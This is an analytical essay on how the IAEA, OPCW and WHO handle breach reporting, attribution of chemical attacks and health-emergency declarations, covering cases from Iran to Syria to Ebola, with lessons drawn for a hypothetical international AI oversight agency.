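In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei raised this with Iran's atomic energy chief in September, and they agreed on an October visit, which Iran put off until February 2003. During the visit Iran admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant, and inspectors confirmed that Iran had imported uranium without declaring it. In his first written report to the Board, on 6 June 2003, ElBaradei described "a number of failures" to report material and facilities and called them "a matter of concern".

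The United States wanted the report to say "non-compliance", which on its reading of the Statute would send Iran's case to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were about to negotiate with Iran and did not want that. The word had caused no trouble with Iraq, Romania and North Korea because, according to Rockwood, Board members broadly agreed about the breach and about informing the Council. This time they disagreed, and ElBaradei asked the agency's legal office what he was obliged to write.

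The lawyers concluded that the director-general could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and what to call it. They saw no legal difference between "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply". That November they also concluded that the Board could choose whether to pass a finding on to the Security Council, despite the "shall" in Article XII.C. The staff did not share this second conclusion with the Board, even though it concerned the Board's own powers. More than twelve years later, the staff had still not applied the term "non-compliance" to Iran or in any later case, according to Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*.

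The 10 November 2003 report to the Board was far more damaging than the first. It stated that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities, with "resultant breaches of its obligation to comply". It also stated that there was so far no evidence linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme, a statement Findlay considers technically true but unnecessary. The American governor told the Board that the agency was dismissing important facts its own investigation had uncovered.

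ElBaradei explained later that he had avoided "non-compliance" so as not to prejudice the Board. People sympathetic to him told Findlay that he had another motive, which was to leave time for diplomacy after the invasion of Iraq. Australia and an international commission on disarmament complained that he had let politics into a technical judgment. But governments had by then come to treat the word as a trigger, so he would help one side or the other whether or not he used it. The Board's resolution of 26 November repeated his terms, "breaches" and "failures", which suggests that his wording influenced the Board anyway.

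The Board then put off its verdict for almost two years. In October 2003 Iran had promised the three European governments that it would suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. The following March, the United States and Iran each privately asked ElBaradei for help wording the Board's next resolution. In November 2004 Iran agreed to a second European deal on condition that the Europeans would not support sending the case to the Security Council. For the first half of 2005 ElBaradei gave the Board only oral reports on Iran.

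The second deal collapsed after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election in June 2005 and his government resumed uranium conversion. On 24 September the Board voted by 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C, but it did not yet report Iran to the Security Council. In November it delayed a report again to allow time for a Russian offer to enrich uranium jointly with Iran. Iran rejected the offer and in January 2006 began removing IAEA seals from equipment at Natanz. On 4 February the Board voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to have the director-general report Iran to the Security Council. Its resolution did not repeat the word "non-compliance". The Security Council first imposed sanctions that December.

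The vote to go to the Security Council came 32 months after the first written report. Slow inspections account for only some of this, since the Board had a report of concealment and breaches in November 2003 and took another 22 months to declare non-compliance. The delay had some value, because Iran suspended enrichment for part of it and acted as if it were already bound by the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access, which taught inspectors a good deal. Immediately after the February 2006 vote, Iran announced that it would stop applying the protocol. An automatic verdict in 2003 might have ended that access two years earlier, and nobody can say whether earlier sanctions would have been worth losing it.

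### Who edits the inspectors' reports

The safeguards department drafts a report on a suspected breach, but the director-general signs it and presents it to the Board. Staff and governments have argued for years over how much of the draft he may change. Of the first five directors-general, only one was a nuclear scientist.

Hans Blix, who preceded ElBaradei, reportedly did not alter the drafts, because he had already consulted inspectors and governments so widely. Blix had five advisers to review the department's submissions. ElBaradei had ten, and he required the department to send his office early drafts so that he could adjust the language. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, says that ElBaradei never substantially altered a report, but did ask inspectors to justify their recommendations and sometimes suggested waiting until a situation was clearer. Heinonen complains that waiting gave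 the guilty party time to fix the problem. John Bolton, then a senior American official, accused ElBaradei of cutting revealing details about an Iranian workshop from a 2003 draft, but Findlay points out that Bolton's own memoir describes some of what the finished report disclosed about the workshop.

Amano closed the external relations office, reportedly because its staff were too close to ElBaradei, and expanded his own office. He apparently stayed out of technical details and cared mainly about whether he could defend the conclusions. His chief of staff, Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, reportedly accompanied the head of safeguards to meetings with Iranian and Syrian representatives.

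Most of this evidence comes from people who took sides, and outsiders cannot compare the drafts with the final reports. Even so, changing a report's tone is different from delaying it. ElBaradei once asked for less sensational words to describe forged documents about uranium sales to Iraq, but the Board still learned that they were forgeries. If a Director General holds a case back for three months, the Board cannot act on it, or even object to the delay, because it doesn't know the case exists.

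Inspectors can also disagree among themselves. Yousry Abushady, an IAEA section head who did not work on Syria, argued that the building at Dair Alzour could not have been a reactor. The department considered his argument and overruled him. An AI agency could let its council see such decisions by sending it an annex written and signed by the technical staff, including any dissents, with a covering assessment by the director-general. Some staff would probably write more cautiously if they knew that governments would read the whole annex.

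### Iran from 2025 to 2026

On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the Board a comprehensive report concluding that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iranian officials accused Grossi of writing a biased report that had served as a pretext for the attack.

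An operation of that size takes more than a day to prepare, so the order of events does not show that the finding caused the attack. The accusation matters even if it is unfair, because a government that expects an inspector's report to lead to air strikes will be reluctant to let inspectors in. The agency cannot promise that strikes won't follow, because it does not control what other states do with its findings.

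In November 2025 the Board adopted a resolution calling on Iran to account for its enriched uranium and to cooperate over the bombed sites. It repeated the demand on 10 June 2026 but did not refer the matter to the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Iran dismissed that resolution as politicized, its state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026).

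The Board reported Iran to the Council in September 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*; Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Almost 15 months had passed since the finding, compared with just over four months in 2005 and 2006. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned by a separate route in September 2025, so this time the Board's report did not decide whether Iran would face them.

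A senior Russian diplomat called the September resolution "disgraceful" and blamed Western members of the Board, according to Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board's 'disgraceful' resolution against Iran* (2026). An opinion piece, Press TV's *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026), accused Western powers of using nuclear oversight to pressure Iran and of undermining the agency's independence. Both complaints were mainly about governments, whereas the Iranian attacks on Grossi the year before were about the staff's report, even though the Board had reached the verdict.

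### Should staff say that a state is in breach?

Findlay favors leaving the judgment to the Board, in large part to protect the staff's reputation. He argues that if the staff declared a breach and the Board then refused to support them, the agency's credibility would suffer badly. He approves of the 2003 decision to drop the word "non-compliance" because it makes clear that governments must take responsibility for accusing another government. In his 2016 article, he still asked the staff to provide analysis rather than just raw data, and to indicate clearly where there is evidence of breaches.

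Goldschmidt thinks vagueness is harmful because it let Iran argue that the Board had no legal basis for going to the Security Council when the inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". He proposes that any special report on a particular state should count as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly says otherwise. He would also have the Board retroactively declare that South Korea and Egypt had been in breach, and report both to the Council for information only. He thinks treating Egypt's breach as minor made it harder to hold other states to the rules. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, yet the Board did not consider it trivial when Iran tested centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride.

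One objection is that staff would respond by moving awkward cases from special reports to the less detailed annual report. Goldschmidt considers this unlikely, because a cover-up would ruin the agency if the breach later turned out to be part of a weapons programme. He also cites Libya as proof that a state can go before the Security Council without suffering for it. The United States lifted sanctions on Libya within weeks of the Board's finding.

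Findlay objects that Goldschmidt's proposal would make automatic a process that has benefited from flexibility, and that a director-general could avoid it by writing that a case was not one of non-compliance. The second objection is stronger, because governments that used to lobby over the term "non-compliance" would lobby over the disclaimer instead. The first is weaker because Goldschmidt would still let the Board decline to make a formal finding. The two nearly agree about reporting to the Security Council, since Findlay also wants the Board to report even minor and corrected breaches, at least for information.

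The Iran case suggests that the dispute over the word "non-compliance" was mostly about its consequences. ElBaradei could tell the Board that Iran had breached its obligation to comply, which his own lawyers considered the same thing, because only "non-compliance" appeared to oblige the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by separating the finding from the penalty. Staff could state that Norland had failed to report a run above the limit, and how confident they were, while any penalty would need a separate vote. Staff would still face pressure over their wording, but less, because it would no longer determine whether Norland was punished.

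## How the OPCW came to name the users of chemical weapons

The IAEA's staff dropped the word "non-compliance" in 2003 and left governments to make the accusation. The OPCW's staff do not declare breaches either, but since 2018 their job has included naming who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans all use of chemical weapons, does not clearly give them that job. States gave it to them only after trying two other arrangements.

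Under the Convention, the Technical Secretariat's inspectors verify what states have declared, watch them destroy their chemical weapons, and visit chemical plants. If the staff cannot resolve doubts about a state with its government, they must tell the Executive Council. The Council considers the case and can take it to the plenary, which can suspend a member's rights. Governments are responsible for accusing other states. A government can ask another to explain itself through the Council, or demand a challenge inspection on the other's territory, which the Council can stop only by a three-quarters vote.

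Fernando Arias, then director-general, told the Council in October 2025 that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Five months later, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), he said that allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war worried him, but that his staff could only monitor events because no government had sent a sufficiently substantiated request. At the same session, five European governments that had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned formally asked Russia to explain. The Council forwarded their request, heard statements and kept the matter on its agenda, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

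### Was a chemical used, and by whom?

An earlier director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, had interpreted his powers more broadly. In April 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks in Syria, he set up a Fact-Finding Mission although no member had demanded a formal investigation. He relied on his general duty to uphold the Convention and on the Syrian government's agreement to let the team in.

The Fact-Finding Mission could determine whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who had used it. By mid-2019 it had found use or likely use in at least 39 incidents, according to the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019). This limit made the mission easier for Syria and its allies to accept. It also kept the mission from naming a user even though witnesses often described chlorine cylinders falling from helicopters, which only the government and its allies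 flew.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a second body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments behind chemical attacks (OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2016). It could investigate only where the Fact-Finding Mission had already found that an attack took place or probably did. The United Nations reported that it identified the users in four of its first nine cases and named the Syrian armed forces in three of those. By the end of 2017 it had attributed four incidents to the Syrian government, including the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and two to Islamic State.

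The mechanism needed the Security Council's approval to continue beyond its fixed term, and Russia vetoed three attempts to extend it. The first two, on 24 October and 16 November 2017, each received 11 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The third, a Japanese proposal on 17 November to extend it by only 30 days, received 12 in favour and 2 against, with 1 abstention. Russia objected at first that the Council was voting before it had seen the report on Khan Shaykhun, and later that the report was unsound because no investigator had visited the town. Russia's own draft, which would have kept the mechanism but changed how it worked, got four votes. The mechanism closed that November. The Fact-Finding Mission continued to confirm attacks, but nobody had the authority to determine who was responsible for them.

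### The vote of June 2018

No country has a veto in the OPCW's plenary. In May 2018, after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury and another suspected gas attack in Syria, eleven governments asked for a special session. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that even the agenda went to a vote, and was adopted by 98 to 9. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British draft decision, and none got more than 23 votes. Russia and China proposed a rival draft but withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi also withdrew.

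On 27 June the plenary adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, counted 26 abstentions. Russia, China, Iran and Syria voted against the draft, but so did India, South Africa and the Philippines. The draft needed a two-thirds majority, as al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) noted, and abstentions do not count towards the total. It therefore passed with 77 percent of the vote. If abstentions had counted, it would have received 62 percent and failed.

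OPCW members usually decide by consensus. After a majority overrode a minority on attribution, members could not reach consensus on the 2019 budget because it included money for that work, according to CBW Events, a research group that follows chemical and biological weapons.

Under paragraph 10 of the decision, the Secretariat must "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission has found to be certain or likely and on which the joint mechanism never reported. Outside Syria, the staff have much less authority. A state investigating an attack on its own territory may ask for expert help in identifying the attackers, but Arias said in March 2026 that independent attribution in any other country would require a new decision by the political bodies for each case. His staff had visited Ukraine three times by then and confirmed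 that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot control agent that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, but they had no mandate to establish independently who had used it.

The 2018 decision has no end date, so attribution continues even if states disagree about it. The joint mechanism ended because states could not agree to renew it, and Russia only had to block the renewal votes. Abolishing the mechanism's successor would take another two-thirds vote. States still control the budget, but opponents of attribution now have to win votes to stop it.

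### Did the plenary have the power to decide this?

Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative at the OPCW, told the Council in October 2025 that any activity aimed at identifying violators "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention", and that members had breached the Convention by adopting the 2018 decision, as reported in TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). On this view, the Convention gives the staff a list of tasks that does not include naming culprits, and the plenary amended the treaty while pretending to apply it. The difference between amending and applying the treaty matters because a single vote against defeats a formal amendment, so Russia could have blocked one by itself.

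The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) opens by citing Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows the plenary to take decisions on any matter within the treaty's scope and tells it to oversee implementation, review compliance and act to promote the treaty's object and purpose. It also cites a passage in the Convention's annex on verification that requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report any information that might help to identify the origin of the weapons. Paragraph 10 of the decision borrows this language to require the staff to report "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the chemicals.

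The annex helps the British side less than it first appears to, because a duty to pass on clues found in a laboratory is much narrower than a mandate for a permanent team to look for culprits. The general powers in Article VIII are a stronger basis, but if they let the plenary do anything it thought would promote the treaty's purpose, the treaty would hardly need an amendment procedure. The decision is defensible because it takes little from states. The Council and the plenary still judge whether a member has broken the Convention, and the staff got no new power to compel anyone to cooperate. No court has ruled on whether the decision was lawful.

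The disagreement also deprived the investigators of evidence. In 2019 Syria announced that it did not recognize the decision and would refuse a visa to the new team's coordinator, according to the United Nations (2019). When the staff asked Russia in January 2022 for information about an attack, Russia replied that the Convention's duty to cooperate did not apply because the decision was invalid. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this quarrel by stating whether staff may name the company or government behind a violation.

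### How the Investigation and Identification Team works

The Secretariat gave the job to a new unit, the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work in June 2019. No state has to make an accusation to open a case, and the Council does not vote on which attacks the team examines. By then the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed 39 incidents, and the joint mechanism had already attributed six of them. The team chose nine to begin with, based on the number of casualties, the type of chemical, the information already available and the chance of finding more. Arias's rule that the staff cannot initiate an investigation therefore needs a qualification, because states opened a class of cases in a single vote and the staff have since chosen which of them to investigate.

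The team is separate from the Fact-Finding Mission. It starts with the mission's finding, then gathers its own evidence and commissions new analyses from outside experts and laboratories. In 2019 the people working in or supporting it came from 13 countries, none of which was a permanent member of the Security Council. However, both the team and the mission belong to the Secretariat and answer to the director-general, and since June 2025 a single Office of Special Missions has coordinated their work.

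The team names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the person, group or government was involved. International commissions of inquiry use the same standard, which is lower than what a criminal court requires. The team sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration". It also shares evidence with a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors.

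The team says in every report that it can neither convict individuals nor make a final finding that a state has violated the Convention. It describes its conclusions as factual and leaves others to decide whether the conduct was wrongful. Letting staff establish the facts leaves states less to decide when the rule is simple. The Convention bans every use of chemical weapons, so once the staff establish that a government's helicopter dropped chlorine on a town as a weapon, the Council has almost nothing left to interpret. In Norland's case, by contrast, the council would still have to decide whether two 30-day training runs count as one.

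### The findings so far

| Report | Attack | Whom the team named | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Syrian air force | Sarin in two, chlorine in one |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force | Chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force | Chlorine |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State | Sulfur mustard |
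| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force | Chlorine |

The Marea report is some evidence against the charge that the team existed only to blame the Syrian government. The three incidents still outstanding from the team's original list all date from April 2014.

In its report on Kafr Zeita, the OPCW (2026) concluded that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian military unit, dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine near a hospital. The gas injured 35 people whom the OPCW could name and affected dozens more. The investigators also considered whether someone had staged the attack by planting a cylinder from an earlier strike or by filming people who pretended to be ill. They reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and specialists simulated over 40,000 possible paths for the cylinder, which the OPCW had held since April 2017.

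This was the first case in which Syria cooperated with the team. Rebels had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let the investigators into the country and gave them documents. The team still did not visit Kafr Zeita, partly for security reasons and partly because its experts expected to find little there so long after the attack.

The report came out more than nine years after the attack. The Fact-Finding Mission took more than five of those years to confirm that someone had used chlorine, and the second team has no authority to start until the first has finished. Having two groups examine the same evidence catches mistakes, but it is slow when one has to wait for the other. If an AI agency took nine years to name who had trained a model, nobody would still be using that model.

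### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held city near Damascus that government forces were about to retake. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets in response. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas. It said the chemical may have come from two industrial cylinders.

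Two inspectors thought the evidence did not support this. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had studied the cylinders and the damage around them. In a paper that leaked in May 2019, he judged it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the first draft of the mission's report, emailed senior officials in June 2018 to protest that an edited version misrepresented the facts. He argued that the samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds, which could have come from ordinary products such as bleach, and that the symptoms of the dead did not fit chlorine. WikiLeaks published the email in November 2019. Russia and Syria, which had said from the start that rebels staged the attack, took up both men's arguments.

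Arias appointed outside investigators to look into the leaks. They reported in February 2020 that both inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. They also found that Whelan had left the OPCW before most of the analysis took place, and that Henderson had only assisted the Fact-Finding Mission and was not a member of it. Henderson disputes this description of his role. Arias concluded that the two men were not whistleblowers and had refused to accept that the evidence did not support their views. The inquiry was about confidentiality and did not test the engineering or the chemistry, so it could not settle whether the two men were right.

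The Investigation and Identification Team did examine those questions. It concluded in its January 2023 report (OPCW, 2023) that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that gas from one of them killed 43 people whom it could name. The investigators considered whether someone had carried the cylinders to holes left by earlier shelling, brought in bodies from elsewhere or splashed bleach around. They consulted a toxicologist and two trajectory and ballistics experts, all new to the case, added a third laboratory to the two that the first mission had used, and commissioned drop tests from two outside institutions. They asked Syria and Russia for evidence of staging and received nothing concrete.

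This is much stronger evidence than either the first report or Henderson's paper, and it directly contradicts his conclusion, but it has gaps. Syria never let the team visit the site, and in July 2021 it announced that the two cylinders, which it had promised to keep safe, had been destroyed, so nobody can now repeat the measurements on them. The same Secretariat also ran the second investigation, under the director-general who had publicly dismissed the dissenters, so it was unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusted him.

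An annex of signed dissents, like the one an AI agency could send its council, might have limited the damage. Governments hostile to the finding would still have quoted Henderson's paper, but staff would have had less reason to leak it.

### What states did with the findings

The first report on Ltamenah produced the strongest reaction. In July 2020 the Executive Council voted to condemn the attacks and express concern that Syria had evidently failed to declare and destroy all its weapons, as HSToday reported. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, disclose the rest of its stockpile and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

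In April 2021 the plenary suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organization. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. The OPCW had never before imposed such a penalty on a member, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria remained bound by the Convention and could still attend meetings. The suspension did not make Assad's government cooperate, and the investigators gained access only after he fell.

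As Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the plenary had also decided that Syria would regain its rights once the director-general confirmed that it had completed the measures the Council had demanded. States had imposed the penalty by a political vote but made lifting it depend on a technical finding. While Assad was in power, this arrangement protected the suspension from diplomatic deals. After he fell, it kept the penalty on a government that was helping inspectors find his weapons, because nobody could honestly certify that the work was complete.

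The new authorities' record of cooperation was good but imperfect. In January 2026 inspectors arrived at a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, and officials told them that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard in December. Arias circulated his letter of complaint to every member because a 2013 Council decision required him to share such information. He therefore did not have to choose between embarrassing a cooperative government and keeping quiet, whereas ElBaradei had been free to decide when to tell the IAEA Board about awkward discoveries.

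In May, inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The staff had told the Council for years that Assad's government had hidden part of its programme, and the find supported that claim. Syria amended its declaration in June.

Syria had not met the condition for regaining its rights, so states changed who decided. In November 2025 the plenary authorized the Council to restore those rights on the basis of progress, without waiting for the director-general's confirmation. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors, citing "a significant change in circumstances" (L'Orient Today, *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). Ten days earlier, 19 of the 26 questions the staff had raised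 about Syria's declaration were still open. The decision left them open, and the Council could make a political judgment without the staff having to certify something they did not believe.

The Kafr Zeita report led to no comparable decision. The Council received it in March 2026, and four delegations and a group of states represented by Spain made statements. By then the government responsible for the attack no longer existed, so suspending Syria's rights again would have punished its successor. The finding can now be used only in criminal cases against the people who ordered and carried out the attack, and neither the Secretariat nor the Council can try them.

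## Decisions a director-general takes alone: WHO health emergencies

Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, a binding set of rules with 197 parties, allows the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare an international health emergency without a vote. Neither the WHO's plenary, the World Health Assembly, nor its 34-member Executive Board takes part in the decision. On the four-level scale of delegation, this is the highest level, where the staff's decision is final.

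States granted this power after a director-general had acted without it. In 2003 China concealed early cases of the lung disease SARS. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then head of the WHO, advised travellers to stay away from Hong Kong, Guangdong and later Toronto, although no rule authorized her to do so. Two years later the Health Assembly rewrote the International Health Regulations and gave her successors formal authority to declare an international health emergency.

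### From an outbreak to a declaration

The process starts with information, most of which comes from the government that has most to lose by sharing it. Each state must assess unusual outbreaks using a decision chart in the Regulations and notify the WHO within 24 hours if one may amount to an international emergency. WHO staff can also pick up reports from doctors or the press, but they must ask the government to confirm these before acting on them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. The staff can offer to help investigate, but they have no right to enter the country. If the government declines and the risk is serious, the staff "should" tell other states what they know. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the older text said only that they "may".

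A director-general who thinks an emergency is under way must consult the affected state, but the state has no veto. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whom the director-general picks, mostly from a standing roster. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state, which may also present its case but cannot ask for a postponement. The director-general makes the final determination after receiving the committee's advice.

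The Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. They set no number of cases at which an event becomes "extraordinary". The director-general must weigh the state's information, the decision chart, the committee's advice, the science, and the risk that the event will harm health, spread further or disrupt travel and trade. A state that thinks the director-general has misapplied the Regulations can take the dispute to the Health Assembly, which normally meets once a year.

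After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. A state may go further than the advice. If its measures seriously disrupt international traffic, it must give the WHO its reasons, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot force it to. The COVID-19 declaration came with advice against travel restrictions. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China.

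A declaration is therefore a technical finding that triggers advice, not a ruling on whether a government complied with the Regulations. The director-general can make the same declaration whether a government reported its first case within hours or hid cases for a month, and the Regulations set up no body to rule that the government that hid cases broke them. For an AI agency, the nearest equivalent would be a public warning that a model trained in Norland endangers other countries, which would leave open whether the company should have reported the training run. The WHO's record is good evidence about who should issue warnings, but only weak evidence about who should judge compliance.

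### Four emergencies and a fifth

| Outbreak | Declared | Reported cases at the time | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | Fewer than 50 confirmed | In favour |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | About 1,700, including suspected cases | In favour |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 confirmed | Divided a week earlier, then in favour |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | More than 16,000 | Nine against, six in favour |
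| Ebola, Central and East Africa | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | Met two days later and agreed |

Margaret Chan, director-general from 2007 to 2017, made the first declaration in April 2009, when a new influenza virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States. Critics later accused the WHO of raising a false alarm, but most of them meant a separate decision that June, when Chan raised the pandemic alert to its highest level. That activated some governments' advance contracts for vaccine. The virus proved milder than many had feared, and governments ended up with millions of unused doses. Some people suspected that drug companies had influenced the WHO, partly because it had kept the names of its committee members secret. An outside review in 2011 found no evidence of commercial influence but criticized the secrecy, and the amended Regulations now require the director-general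 to tell states who sat on the committee. The criticism that the WHO acted too early is weak when applied to the April declaration, since nobody could yet know how severe the virus was. Researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

Five years later Chan faced the opposite complaint, that she had acted too slowly. The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. Chan needed no council's approval to convene an emergency committee, but she did not do so until August, when more than 900 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. An independent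 panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, called the delay unjustifiable. Some observers suspected that the H1N1 criticism had made Chan cautious. This is plausible but hard to prove. If true, it would mean that the same official's bias changed direction between two emergencies.

The COVID-19 delay was much shorter. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened a committee on 22 January 2020, when there were fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all in China. Its members were still split after a second day of talks, and several thought a declaration was too early, given that the Regulations had no intermediate level of alert. Tedros did not declare an emergency. He flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping, and reconvened the committee on 30 January. By then the virus had reached 18 other countries. Almost all the members now supported a declaration, and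 Tedros made it that day.

Tedros could legally have declared the emergency on 23 January. He waited another week because he deferred to a divided committee, not because a rule required it. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak already met the criteria by 22 January. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration, so the week's delay probably mattered less than their inaction that month.

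Mpox, then called monkeypox, was the first case in which a director-general went against his advisers. A committee advised against a declaration in June 2022, and when it met again on 21 July, it did not reach a consensus (WHO, 2022). Two days later Tedros declared an emergency and disclosed that nine members had been against it and six in favour, according to Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency*. He argued that the virus had spread fast to many countries new to it, through modes of transmission "about which we understand too little". Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022) reported that he also called the split "very close" for a group that usually decides by consensus. Members who opposed a declaration pointed out that few patients were severely ill and that most cases were among men who have sex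 with men, whom a declaration might stigmatize.

No director-general had done this before, according to DW's *Monkeypox* (2022). Clare Wenham, a global health scholar at the London School of Economics, called it "big, unprecedented decision-making" in EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022). Until then, the committee had much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, though it never had formal authority. During the 2018 to 2020 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, the committee advised against a declaration three times, and Tedros followed its advice each time.

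In May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency before a committee had met, the first time this had happened, according to WHO (2026). Ebola had broken out again in the Congo, this time from Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment, and two infected travellers had turned up in Uganda's capital within 24 hours of each other. Tedros consulted both governments before making the declaration on 17 May, and WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives reasons under each part of the definition. The committee endorsed the declaration on 19 May.

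The legal basis is open to dispute. Under Article 12, if the director-general and the affected states agree, the director-general must seek the committee's views on the recommendations, which suggests that the declaration can come first. But another paragraph includes the committee's advice in what the director-general must consider before deciding. Neither affected state had a reason to raise the issue, since both had agreed.

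The declaration came much faster than in 2014, but it did not stop the disease. By 2 July there were 1,406 confirmed cases and 438 deaths, and that week attackers burned down a treatment centre, according to Global Issues' *Taking the world's temperature* (2026). It is impossible to tell from one outbreak whether a slower declaration would have led to many more cases.

### What remains when nobody has to vote

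The IAEA's Board took 22 months to reach a verdict on the breaches reported in Iran. No WHO declaration has had to wait for a majority of governments, and in 2026 the process took days. But the 2014 case shows that a single official can also wait for months. The Regulations give the director-general no deadline for convening a committee, and no other body can declare the emergency if the director-general does nothing. Giving one person the final say removes the risk of a deadlocked council but adds the risk that this person fails to act. An AI treaty could reduce that risk with a simple requirement that the director-general publish a reasoned yes or no within a few days of a serious report.

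A director-general who can decide alone may still lack the information to decide well. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff noticed a public statement from Wuhan about unexplained pneumonia. They asked China for verification the next day and got an answer on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome for about a week before anyone published it. The Associated Press obtained recordings of WHO officials complaining privately about the missing data while the organization praised China in public. WHO had reason to praise China because it needed Beijing's permission to send experts. A joint mission did not begin work until 16 February. An AI agency without a right of entry would be in a similar position if Norland's company refused to hand over its logs.

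A government that expects a declaration to bring travel bans has a motive to report an outbreak late. In the 2026 declaration, the director-general tried to weaken that motive by thanking the Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" and telling other countries that border closures "have no basis in science". But this advice is not binding, so the director-general cannot promise an honest government that its neighbours will keep their borders open.

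Having one decision-maker also gives critics one person to blame. When the IAEA's Board delays, 35 governments share the responsibility. Chan took the criticism for both 2009 and 2014, and in 2020 President Donald Trump suspended American funding while accusing the WHO of covering up for China. A committee partly protects directors-general from such criticism, which may explain why they followed its advice for so long. Tedros overrode the committee two months after winning his second and last term, when he no longer needed to seek re-election. But Chan was also in her last term in 2014, and she still did not act quickly.

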